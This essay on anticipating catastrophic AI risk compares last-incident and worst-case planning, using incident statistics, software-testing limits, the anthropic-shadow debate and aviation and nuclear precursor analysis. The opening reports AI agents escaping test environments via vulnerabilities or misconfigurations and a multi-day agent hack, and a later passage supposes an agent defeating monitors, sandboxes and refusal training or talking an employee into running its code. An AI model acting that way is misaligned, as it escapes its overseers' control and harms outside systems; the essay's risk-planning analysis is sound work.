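# Planning for the last incident or for the worst case: how to anticipate catastrophic AI risk

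## What do planning for the last incident and planning for the worst case mean?

Planners trying to prevent an AI catastrophe can start from the accidents that have already happened or from the worst accident that could happen. Suppose an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, breaks out of the closed environment where its developer was testing it. One planner asks how the agent got out, finds an unguarded network connection and closes it. Another asks what the most damaging agent of the next two years could do if it got out by any route, and works backwards to the safeguards needed by then. The example resembles a real incident, a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*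 (2026).

Closing the route is last-incident planning, which means choosing safeguards by asking what would have stopped the most recent incident. Its advantages are that nobody in the organisation can dispute that the danger exists, and engineers can test the repair by running the same agent against it. But the repair covers only the route that this agent happened to use. A threat hunter at the security firm Forescout noted in *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* (TechRadar, 2026) that the agent escapes of 2026 were similar but not identical. In some, models exploited software vulnerabilities to get past their isolation. In others, a configuration error had left open a route to the internet, which patching those vulnerabilities would not close.

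Planning for the worst case avoids that narrowness but leaves the planner with less evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference that loss-of-control events have so far occurred in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). A planner preparing for such an event in the markets has no past case to study. They have to assume how the AI agent gets in, how fast it trades and when somebody stops it, and a sceptical finance director can dispute every one of those assumptions.

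### Terms

An **incident** is an event in which a system did harm or acted outside its permitted limits. A delivery van that runs a red light has had an incident even if the junction was empty. A **near miss** is an event that could have done serious harm but did not, through luck or a remaining safeguard. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) attributes the escape to "the conditions prevailing at the time", which may be different next time. If the van runs the light and a cyclist brakes in time, the event is both an incident and a near miss.

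A **precursor** is an incident that completes part of the sequence leading to a catastrophe. If the van's brakes leak half their fluid on a flat road, the driver may notice only a soft pedal, but on a steep hill the same leak would lead to a crash. The IAEA uses the term more narrowly, for an initiating event that could lead to accident conditions. A precursor need not have come close to disaster. An agent that escapes and then sits idle has harmed nobody, but it has completed a step that many of the worse scenarios require.

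A **failure mode** is a particular way a system can go wrong. For example, a door lock can jam shut or fail to latch, and oiling it to prevent jamming does not make it latch.

A **worst-case bound** is the most severe event that a plan is meant to withstand. A household that keeps three months' wages in the bank has set its bound at three months without work, even if no one in the family has put it that way. The **design basis** is the regulatory form of such a bound, the set of events that a plant must be built to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis accident* (2021) applies the term to a hypothetical accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems needed for public health and safety. The US Department of Energy's *Design Basis* gives a broader definition that includes values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds of design".

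The bound is a choice. Events worse than it remain possible, and somebody has decided to build without fully providing for them. The NRC acknowledges this in its entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* (2017), which covers accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts still study such sequences to learn what a design can withstand.

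A **conservative assumption** overstates the danger. For example, an engineer might design a bridge as if loaded lorries stood bumper to bumper in every lane. A **safety margin** is the distance between expected conditions and the point of failure. If ordinary traffic puts 20 tonnes on a span that fails at 60, the margin is 40 tonnes. Conservative assumptions are a common way to obtain a margin, but the margin can shrink while the assumptions stay the same, as when corrosion weakens the steel. For nuclear sites, the IAEA's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* treats robustness as a matter of how much margin remains when an outside event, such as a flood, exceeds the design basis.

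### Risk, and the catastrophe that can happen only once

Risk combines the probability of an event with its consequence. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the two for each possible event and add up the results, which gives the expected loss. A warehouse fire that costs $1 million and happens once in ten years has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A disaster that costs $10 billion and happens once in 100,000 years has the same expected loss. An insurer with a few hundred warehouses can check the fire figure against its claims within a few years, but nobody can check the disaster figure that way.

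Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the insurer's version of this sum in order to ask how anyone could estimate catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI. In their notation the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The formula separates how often things go wrong from how badly. To use it, an analyst must specify how large the losses are likely to be once an event occurs, and that, they point out, requires knowing something about what could go wrong. Insurers of warehouses know. For AI the knowledge is largely missing, and the formula cannot supply it.

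Most technologies became safer through trial and correction. When a boiler burst, investigators found the weak seam, the makers strengthened it, and fewer boilers burst. This process requires failures that people survive, and enough of them to show whether the repair worked. It does not work for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because there are no earlier cases to learn from and the people it destroys cannot make the correction afterward.

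How likely such an ending is, compared with a slow accumulation of smaller harms, depends on how the harms are distributed. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb et al., 2014) uses this distribution to test whether a decision carries a risk of ruin. No one weighs as much as ten average adults, so no one person can dominate the total weight of a crowd, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people together. Losses distributed like wealth have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are common enough to dominate the total.

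Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains how the distribution of events affects the likely path to ruin. On a bell curve, two separate events that each lie three standard deviations above the average are about 1,800 times as probable as one event at six. Ruin is therefore more likely to come from a series of bad episodes, which leaves time to notice and correct the problem. With a heavy tail, ruin is more likely to come from a single extreme event. If AI harms have a heavy tail, the smaller incidents that trial and correction needs may not come first.

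The Oman Observer opinion piece *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) concludes that if the worst outcomes are preventable, the time to prevent them will come before the evidence is complete. That seems right, but the same reasoning would justify spending any sum to guard against any danger someone can describe, so planners cannot use it alone to decide which dangers to prepare for or when to stop.

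### The Lucretius problem

When people have no record of the catastrophe itself, they treat the worst event on record as the worst that could happen. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, named this the Lucretius problem in *Antifragile* (2012). He gives the example of scribes in Pharaonic Egypt, who tracked the high-water mark of the Nile and used it as their estimate of a future worst case. Risk managers do the same in modern stress testing when they take the worst recession, war or interest-rate move in the records as the worst to come. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *The Lucretius Problem*, Taleb points out that this method is inconsistent, because each of those record events exceeded the worst case known at the time, so the same method would have failed to anticipate it.

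Taleb has Lucretius say that the fool believes the tallest mountain in the world to be equal to the tallest one he has observed. The lines Taleb draws on, from the sixth book of *De Rerum Natura*, contain neither a fool nor a comparison of mountains. Lucretius is explaining the fires of Etna and wants to make the eruption less astonishing. To a reader who protests that it is enormous, he replies that a river seems huge "To him that erstwhile ne'er a larger saw" (in William Ellery Leonard's 1916 translation), as does a tree or a man, though all of them are as nothing beside the whole universe. Taleb turned this into a warning about forecasts, which is fair, since someone who calls the largest thing he has seen "huge" is measuring by his own experience.

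The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *A Simple Black Swan Proof*, without using statistics, that the worst event on record can't be worse than the worst that will ever happen. Either the worst event has already happened, and is the worst on record, or it is still to come and will be worse. The worst past event is therefore a floor for the worst-case bound, but the proof doesn't show whether a planner should build ten per cent higher or ten times higher.

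### Three different mistakes

Failures of foresight include three mistakes with different remedies, though people often describe them all as a failure to imagine how bad things could get. A town behind a flood wall can make all three.

**Underestimating severity.** The town builds a wall to hold back the highest river flood on record, and then a higher one comes. The planners anticipated the right kind of event but underestimated its size, and a higher wall would have been enough. This is the basic form of the Lucretius problem. Similarly, an AI developer might prepare for an escaped agent that breaks into one outside company and then face one that breaks into fifty.

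A plan can miss a kind of failure entirely, as when water comes up through the drains behind a flood wall. A higher wall would not have helped, because the planners never considered the drains. Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those that people have observed, those that they have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Their comparison with medicine shows how unusual the last group is in ordinary regulation. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so the open question is how probable it is at a given dose. With frontier AI, they argue, analysts cannot even list all the relevant events. A developer might guard every network connection and still miss the possibility that an agent could talk an employee into running its code. Only a search for further failure modes could have corrected that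 mistake.

**Planners can miss that the system has changed.** The town's plan was sound when the town adopted it, with a high enough wall and valves in the drains. But over twenty years builders paved the fields upstream, and the same rain now produces a larger flood. Nuclear plants have a related problem that the IAEA calls non-physical ageing, in which equipment or procedures become out of date because knowledge, technology and standards have changed, even if nothing has worn out. The problem is sharper for AI developers because the system itself changes. Tests may show that a model cannot break out of its environment, and the developer may then put a more capable model behind the same safeguards.

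Carpenter and colleagues note that over time the maximum harm could grow, or very bad events short of the maximum could become more likely while the maximum stays the same. In the second case, a planner who keeps raising the worst-case bound is correcting a severity estimate that was already right. The planner needed to reassess the probabilities each time the system changed.

After a disaster, the three mistakes can be hard to tell apart because the loss exceeded the plan in every case. If a larger number in the old plan would have been enough, the planners underestimated severity. If the plan didn't include the event, they missed a kind of failure. If the plan would have worked for the system as it was when they wrote it, they missed how the system changed. A single disaster can involve more than one of these mistakes, and fixing only the most obvious one leaves the others in place.

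### Combining the two approaches

Planners can use both approaches, and Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine for doing so. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe that has not happened. People with experience of underwriting, the insurer's work of pricing risks, estimate how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how large the loss would be, then revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency publishes the story with the revised figures and starts on another. American terrorism-insurance law already makes insurers do part of this. One official exercise asked them what they would lose from a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has ever taken place.

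However, the Atlanta exercise mainly asked for estimates of losses, and an estimate of the probability of an unprecedented event is much harder to defend. The case for the wider routine rests on a mathematical model which assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event and that every story contains all the detail the underwriters need. Real institutions don't meet these assumptions, and the method's proponents accept that it cannot remove the deep uncertainty about AI. Its more modest benefit is that it puts incidents and imagined catastrophes in a common form, so that evidence about one can change the estimate of the other.

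Worst-case thinking can also help to decide which incidents deserve attention. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a framework for tracking "warning shots" of AI loss of control and reporting them to policymakers before a point of no return. People can recognise a warning shot only if they already have an idea of the danger it signals. Otherwise, they would record an AI agent's escape as an ordinary software fault.

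The two planners from the beginning could divide the work. They would close the unguarded connection the same day, since leaving it open helps nobody. Then they would mark the escape in the worst-case scenario as a step they no longer need to assume, and check which later steps still have a safeguard against them. They will still compete for money and staff. How much each should get depends on whether the last incident is a sound guide to the worst one, and on how planners should choose a worst case when the record shows only the least they should prepare for.

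## How much can past incidents tell us about the worst one still to come?

Suppose a planner has 40 incidents on file, ranked by damage, and expects ten more next year. If all 50 come from the same distribution, so that a future incident has the same chance as a past one of reaching any given size, only their dates distinguish the next ten from the last forty. Each of the 50 has a one-in-fifty chance of being the worst. Ten of them lie in the future, so the chance that the worst is still to come is ten in fifty, or 20 per cent. For n past and m future incidents, the chance is

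m / (n + m)

This record rule follows from symmetry and the small assumption that no two incidents tie for worst. The planner doesn't need to know how large losses tend to be, or even whether they have a heavy tail.

If incidents rise in step with use, and the next period brings as much use as all of history so far, it will also bring as many incidents, and the chance that one of them is the worst yet is one half. A fast-growing technology can go through several such periods in a row. After three, the total number of incidents has grown eightfold, and the chance that the worst incident from the original period is still the worst is one in eight.

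A long spell without a new record is weak evidence that the worst has passed. If each of 100 incidents is equally likely to be the worst, the hundredth has only a 1 per cent chance of setting a new record, and there is an even chance that none of the last 50 will.

The rule requires incidents to be independent draws from one distribution. If a faulty software update causes twenty incidents in a week, the planner should probably count them as one. The insurer's formula that Carpenter and colleagues start from has the same weakness, since it treats losses as independent and identically distributed.

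### How far a new record exceeds the old one

Caplan's proof did not show whether a planner should plan for an event ten per cent larger than the worst past one or ten times larger. The answer depends on the tail of the distribution.

A common model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x falls as a power of x. If M is the old record and an incident has beaten it, the chance that its loss exceeds some larger figure x is

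(M/x)^a

where the exponent a measures how quickly extreme losses become rare. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Setting this chance to one half gives the median of the record-beating losses, M × 2^(1/a). Their mean is M plus the area under the curve beyond M, which comes to aM/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1.

With an exponent of 1.5 and an old record of $100 million, half of the incidents that exceed the record cost less than about $159 million. Their mean cost is $300 million because a few cost far more.

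| Exponent a | Median loss, given a new record | Mean loss | Chance of more than 10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26M | 1.5M | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.41M | 2M | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1.59M | 3M | 3.2% |
| 1.1 | 1.88M | 11M | 7.9% |
| 1 | 2M | infinite | 10% |

At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so the average loss never stabilizes, however many incidents the planner collects. Real losses have a ceiling, because an accident can't destroy more than exists, but then the ceiling largely determines the average. With an exponent of 0.5, an old record of $1 billion and a ceiling of $100 trillion, the mean record-beating loss is about $630 billion. If the planner assumes a ceiling ten times higher, the mean rises to about $2 trillion, even though the data on past incidents are the same.

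Past incidents are a much better guide to the worst one to come when losses have thin tails. In the exponential distribution, which Carpenter and colleagues use as their simplest case, the average gap between one record and the next equals the average loss, however high the record is. If the average incident costs $1 million, the worst of a thousand will typically cost about $7.5 million and the next record about $8.5 million. A planner who prepared for a loss 50 per cent above the old record would be fairly safe.

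Combining the tail with the record rule gives the chance that the next period's worst incident will be at least c times the old record. If the next period brings as many incidents as all of history, and history is reasonably long, this chance is roughly c^(−a) / (1 + c^(−a)). With an exponent a of 1.5, there is a 26 per cent chance that the worst incident will be at least double the old record and a 16 per cent chance that it will be at least triple. A plan built to withstand ten times the old record would still have about a 3 per cent chance of being too weak.

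All of this assumes that the planner knows the exponent, but a short record gives only a rough estimate of it. The usual estimate has a standard error of about a/√k, where a is the estimated exponent and k is the number of severe incidents used. With 20 severe incidents and an estimate of 1.5, the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.8 to 2.2. The data are therefore consistent with a mean record-beating loss of less than twice the old record, at the upper end of the range, and with an infinite mean at the lower end.

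### What a clean record shows

The worst outcomes have not happened, so there are no incidents to rank, only a record of tasks that ended without catastrophe. If each task an AI agent carries out has an independent chance p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of n tasks in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3. Any p above 3/n would therefore have produced that record less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians take 3/n as the 95 per cent upper limit on p, a result known as the rule of three.

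After a million runs without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate is still three per million. At that rate, 100 million runs would bring about 300 catastrophes, and a popular service could handle that many runs in days. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But if it were one in a million, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe in the first million runs, and the next 100 million would bring about 100.

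Someone who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees n clean runs, should put the chance that the next n will also be clean at about one half. So if a future period brings as much use as all of history, the chance of something new is about one half, as it is under the record rule.

The runs also have to be independent and realistic. A million runs on minor variations of the same ten tasks are closer to ten trials than to a million, and testing an agent without network access can't show what it would do with that access.

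### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers had run into this limit by 1993, when Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for it to fail. Ten copies would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. A single failure is also too few for a sound estimate, and they noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

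Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the bug and run it again. As the remaining bugs become harder to trigger, a reliability growth model uses the improvement so far to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithm of these figures and extended it to the rate that their target required, about three failures per million billion inputs. By this estimate, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

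Systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes 16 days. Flight controls, however, receive ten inputs a second or more. The tester also has to check whether every answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy does not avoid the need for an impossible amount of testing. If three separately written programs each fail once in a thousand runs, and they fail independently, all three will fail together only once in a billion. But establishing that independence by experiment at such low rates, they argued, would require just as much testing. The same objection applies to an AI developer who multiplies together the failure rates of a monitor, a sealed test environment and a model's training to refuse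 harmful requests. Those failures may not be independent, because a single capable agent might defeat all three safeguards for the same reason.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these sources would raise the level of reliability that engineers could justify, but not by enough, and that engineers would have to accept that the problem currently had no solution. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding safety level, even though another part recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that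 way.

Testing is still useful. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that it can show the rate of unsafe failures to be below some bound, though in practice the bound is too high for systems like avionics. To show that an agent damages a user's files in fewer than one task in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 tasks without such damage, which is feasible. Testing falls short only for failures that must be extremely rare because each one would be so harmful.

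AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can copy a model cheaply. A million copies running at once would get through ten billion hours in about 14 months. The developer would still have to give every copy realistic work and recognise the start of a catastrophe. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model with a newer one.

### When new models change the distribution

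Everything so far has assumed a fixed distribution. Butler and Finelli also assumed that the chance of failure per input was constant, and noted in a footnote that if it changed during a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment. With AI, the assumption fails every time a developer releases a new model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier AI amplifies existing risks and introduces qualitatively new challenges, while most AI risk-management standards were written when AI systems were narrower.

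A change in the rate of incidents is the easiest to handle, because the record rule depends on the number of incidents, not the number of years. Suppose use in the next period will equal all past use, but new models cause twice as many incidents per run as past models. Then m is twice n, and the chance of a new worst incident rises from one half to two thirds. If the new models cause half as many, the chance falls to one third. The planner only has to forecast the number of incidents, but that is difficult.

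Changes in severity make the forecast even less accurate. If every future incident causes s times the harm it would have caused before, and losses have a Pareto tail with exponent a, each incident's chance of beating the old record is multiplied by about s^a, as if there were s^a times as many incidents. If a is 1.5, doubling the severity raises the chance of a new worst incident from 50 to about 74 per cent, and a tenfold increase raises it to about 97 per cent.

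If incidents become more severe, the worst past loss is a poorer guide to the worst future one when losses have a thin tail than when they have a heavy one. With 100 past and 100 future incidents drawn from an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, doubling the severity of the future incidents raises the chance of a new worst incident from 50 to about 98 per cent. The record in a thin tail is only a few times larger than an ordinary loss, so several of the doubled losses exceed it.

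Rate and severity can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that new models cause 80 per cent fewer incidents per run, but that each incident is five times as harmful. The incident count would show a large improvement, though the average harm per run would be unchanged. The chance of a new worst incident would rise from 50 to about 69 per cent, assuming the same exponent of 1.5 and as much use of the new models as of all earlier ones combined.

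A new kind of failure has no past incidents on record. With n equal to zero, the record rule gives a probability of 1, which is true but useless, because the first event of its kind is always the worst so far. Carpenter and colleagues model events that nobody has yet imagined, but we cannot learn how severe such events will be from old incidents, however many we have.

Old incident data can make AI look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If 60 of a company's 100 past incidents involved agents deleting files by accident, and its new models almost never do this, a planner who projects the old rate forward will overestimate the danger and may spend the budget on backups. Repairs have the same effect, because an incident stays on record after its cause has been fixed. A planner who knows only that the model has changed can't tell whether the old figures are too high or too low.

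The rule of three weakens in a similar way. If a new model might be up to ten times as prone to catastrophe as the old one, then the old model's million clean runs give an upper limit of 30 per million for the new one. The factor of ten is somebody's judgement about the two models, and more runs of the old model would not make that judgement more reliable. How soon a planner must revise the factor depends on how fast AI capability is growing.

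### The anthropic shadow

Extinction seems to pose a further problem for anyone who learns from a clean record, because no one could survive to find human extinction in the past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. "Anthropic shadow" is their name for the region of possible history that observers can't see because it is incompatible with their existence.

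In their simplest model, P is the chance of a huge eruption in a given period and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Among the periods that leave survivors, the share containing an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the true probability P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the survivors' estimate is one in eleven. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the true probability is 5.5 times that estimate. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and for events that would certainly kill everyone they advised having "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

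They applied this to a well-known argument about particle accelerators. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had reasoned that accelerator collisions can't destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays have struck it at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues replied that survivors would find the Earth intact however dangerous such collisions were. They allowed that the shadow hardly matters where other evidence is available. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk from passing stars by studying the Sun's neighbourhood. They also noted that we can generally learn little from the statistics of deep history about risks of human origin, among which they included AI.

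Thomas (2024) rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He agrees that, for a given true probability of eruption, survivors should expect to find unusually few eruptions in their past. But a planner has to reason in the other direction, estimating the true probability from the eruptions found. Survival is also evidence about that probability, and the shadow argument omits it.

A small example shows the omission. Suppose people have survived eleven periods, with an eruption in only one of them, and any eruption had a 10 per cent chance of sparing them. They want to compare an eruption probability of one in two per period with one in eleven. If they take their survival for granted, the single eruption favours the higher probability by about four to one, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But their chance of surviving all eleven periods would have been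 only 0.14 per cent at the higher probability, compared with 39 per cent at the lower. Their survival therefore favours the lower probability by about 280 to one, and the two pieces of evidence together favour it by about 72 to one.

The algebra gives the same result in general. The chance of seeing exactly k eruptions in n periods and surviving all of them is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

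The last factor, survival, doesn't contain P, so it cancels when comparing values of P, and the best-fitting value is k/n, the observed frequency. Thomas compares this to a man who flips a coin to learn its bias while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence throughout gives him no further information about the coin.

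A defender of the shadow might answer that the man would have been there to hear a bark, whereas nobody survives a fatal eruption. Thomas responds by imagining a Martian named Jill, who studies the Earth's history and whose own people face no risk of extinction. She could have discovered that humanity was extinct, so she can treat its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, her contemporary on Earth, knows the same facts. They differ only in that each knows which of the two they are, and it is hard to see how that could bear on how often eruptions happen.

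The comparison with the coin is easier to dispute. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who will ever live, and some philosophers think that learning our place among all those people should make us favor worlds with fewer of them. This idea underlies the doomsday argument, according to which humanity is likelier to end early than it seems. On such a view, we might not be able to reason about the chance of an eruption as we would about the chance of heads. Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and that reasoning about a coin shouldn't depend on how the result will affect the future population. He acknowledges that this choice is contested.

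Commenters on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about the paper, examined how much that choice matters. One, trammell, imagined a world that is equally likely to face a 50 per cent risk of destruction after its first period or no risk at all. Under both of the leading theories of how to reason about one's own existence, an observer who reaches the second period should assign the dangerous case a probability of one third. Someone weighing the same two possible chances of rain should reach the same answer after a dry day. In versions with more periods or more planets, the two theories disagree slightly, but survival still lowers the estimate of danger under both. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that a real anthropic shadow would probably appear if people compared themselves only with others living at the same stage of a civilisation's history. Neither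 commenter knew of anyone who had argued for doing so.

Thomas makes the same correction to an estimate of the danger from vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy every planet it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid the shadow by using the date of the Earth's formation, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that such events occur at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas counts the 13.7 billion years without a collapse as evidence and gets at least 4.5 billion years. The rule of three gives about the same figure, since 13.7 divided by 3 is about 4.6.

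Thomas's argument seems stronger. Humanity's long survival is evidence that the natural dangers it has lived with are rare, even though only survivors can examine that evidence. Survivorship bias still arises when someone chooses a sample after the outcome. In Thomas's example, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from their long lives, but would have learned a lot if he had picked the same ten people at random in their youth. An incident study that collects records only from AI companies still in business would have the same problem, because it would miss companies that a disaster had closed.

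The length of the record also limits what we can infer from survival. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the yearly risk of extinction from constant natural causes below about 1 in 67,000, with 95 per cent confidence. That figure doesn't cover AI, which was absent for nearly all of those years. Suppose capable AI agents have been in wide use for three years without a catastrophe, and the yearly risk has stayed the same. The same 95 per cent test would then rule out only a yearly risk above 63 per cent.

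## Where has learning from incidents worked, and why?

Airlines have a much larger record to learn from than AI developers do. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, and eight were fatal. According to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The fatal accident rate fell by more than a third in nine years, even though flying was already very safe.

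Much of the credit for aviation's safety record usually goes to the way the industry handles accidents. After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board establishes the cause. It neither runs airlines nor writes their rules, so it has little reason to protect the airlines or the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules, can then order a repair through an airworthiness directive, which every operator of the affected aircraft type must obey, even if it has never had the problem.

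Airlines also share reports of events that harmed nobody. The practice grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system on the FAA's behalf, because pilots were more likely to admit mistakes to a research agency than to the body that could suspend their licences.

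Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from learning in this way, since engines, navigation and training improved over the same period. ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport* reports that airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for airlines outside it. We can't attribute the whole gap to the audit, because careful airlines may be more willing to undergo one and some of the others fly in regions with poorer airports. But the gap suggests that good aircraft alone don't account for aviation's safety record.

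Learning from incidents also depends on investigators finishing their work. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports IATA's concern that delayed investigations are holding back further improvements.

### Precursor analysis

Nuclear regulators can't learn in the same way, because a country has only a few dozen reactors and can't wait for several meltdowns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead calculates how close ordinary faults came to causing one. It started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after a review committee's advice in 1978 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the steps.

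Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC. A contractor compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency pump, and screens out about 85 per cent of them. An analyst then checks what else was out of order at the plant during each remaining event, because two faults that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

If the event still looks serious, the analyst turns to the plant's risk model, which sets out the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, with a probability for each step. The analyst changes the model to match the event. Anything that failed gets a failure probability of one, and anything that had deteriorated gets a higher probability. Equipment that worked, or that nobody needed, keeps its ordinary chance of failing, since it might not work next time. The model then gives the probability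 that the remaining barriers would also have failed.

For a fault that lay hidden without causing an accident, the result is the increase in risk while the fault was present:

increase = probability of core damage with the fault − probability without it

The NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. This definition is narrower than the one used so far, because an event must meet a numerical threshold as well as complete part of the sequence.

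In February 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found leaking nozzles in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) reports that repairs then uncovered a cavity where boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through the steel around one nozzle. Over about 16.5 square inches, only the stainless-steel cladding still held back the reactor's pressure. The crack in that nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years before staff detected it.

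If the lid had burst, coolant would have poured into the building, and emergency pumps would have replaced it from a tank. Once the tank ran low, the pumps would have had to recirculate the spilled water from a sump in the building. In September the operator reported that debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump's screen, and in October that debris could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps. All three faults had existed together for at least a year.

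The most likely route to core damage began with a large break in the lid. The NRC put the chance of one during that year at 0.03, the chance that debris would then block the sump at 0.2, and the chance that operators would fail to recover from the blockage at 0.8. Multiplying them gives

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

Smaller breaks and other sequences bring the published total to 0.006, or about one in 170, which is six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

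The same figures show why analysts look for faults that overlap. In the NRC's model, a large break has a probability of five in a million in a normal year, and sump failure usually has a probability of 50 in a million. The probability of this route would have been about 1.5 in a million with the corroded lid and a normal sump, and about 0.8 in a million with a sound lid and the dirty sump. With both faults it was about 4,800 in a million, roughly 2,000 times the sum of the two separate risks.

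Precursor analysis draws attention to the sump as well as the reactor lid. The sump wasn't needed during the leak, but any large loss of coolant would have depended on it. A planner who asked only what would have stopped the leak would have ordered more inspections of reactor lids. Precursor analysis treats the leak as evidence about the plant's barriers, which is useful even if the next accident doesn't begin with a leaking lid.

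The final figure looks more precise than it is. The chance of a large break was based partly on experts' estimates of the cavity's size a year earlier, combined with a simulation of how it might have grown. Changing the assumptions about the sump moved the total from a few in a thousand to several in a hundred. But even the lowest result would have made Davis-Besse a significant precursor, so the NRC didn't need an exact figure to know the event was serious.

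Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors at American nuclear plants in 2015–2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Davis-Besse is still the most recent significant precursor, and the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* lists no events at commercial nuclear plants for fiscal 2025. Hunter interprets the lack of a rising trend as a sign that operators and regulators are managing the risk effectively. However, emergency diesel generators accounted for 16 precursors in the past three years, which ties the highest three-year total on record.

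The method also can't count a sequence that is missing from the model. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in December 2017, and in 2024 most of the models still lacked fires or floods inside the plant. Analysts judge those hazards more roughly. Even a long list of precursors may give no weight to a hazard nobody has thought of.

### When a near miss looks like a success

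The Davis-Besse reactor lid held, which an optimist could take as proof that reactor lids are stronger than engineers had thought. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a failed one or a near miss. They rated the near-miss manager similarly to the successful one, although only luck had separated the near miss from failure.

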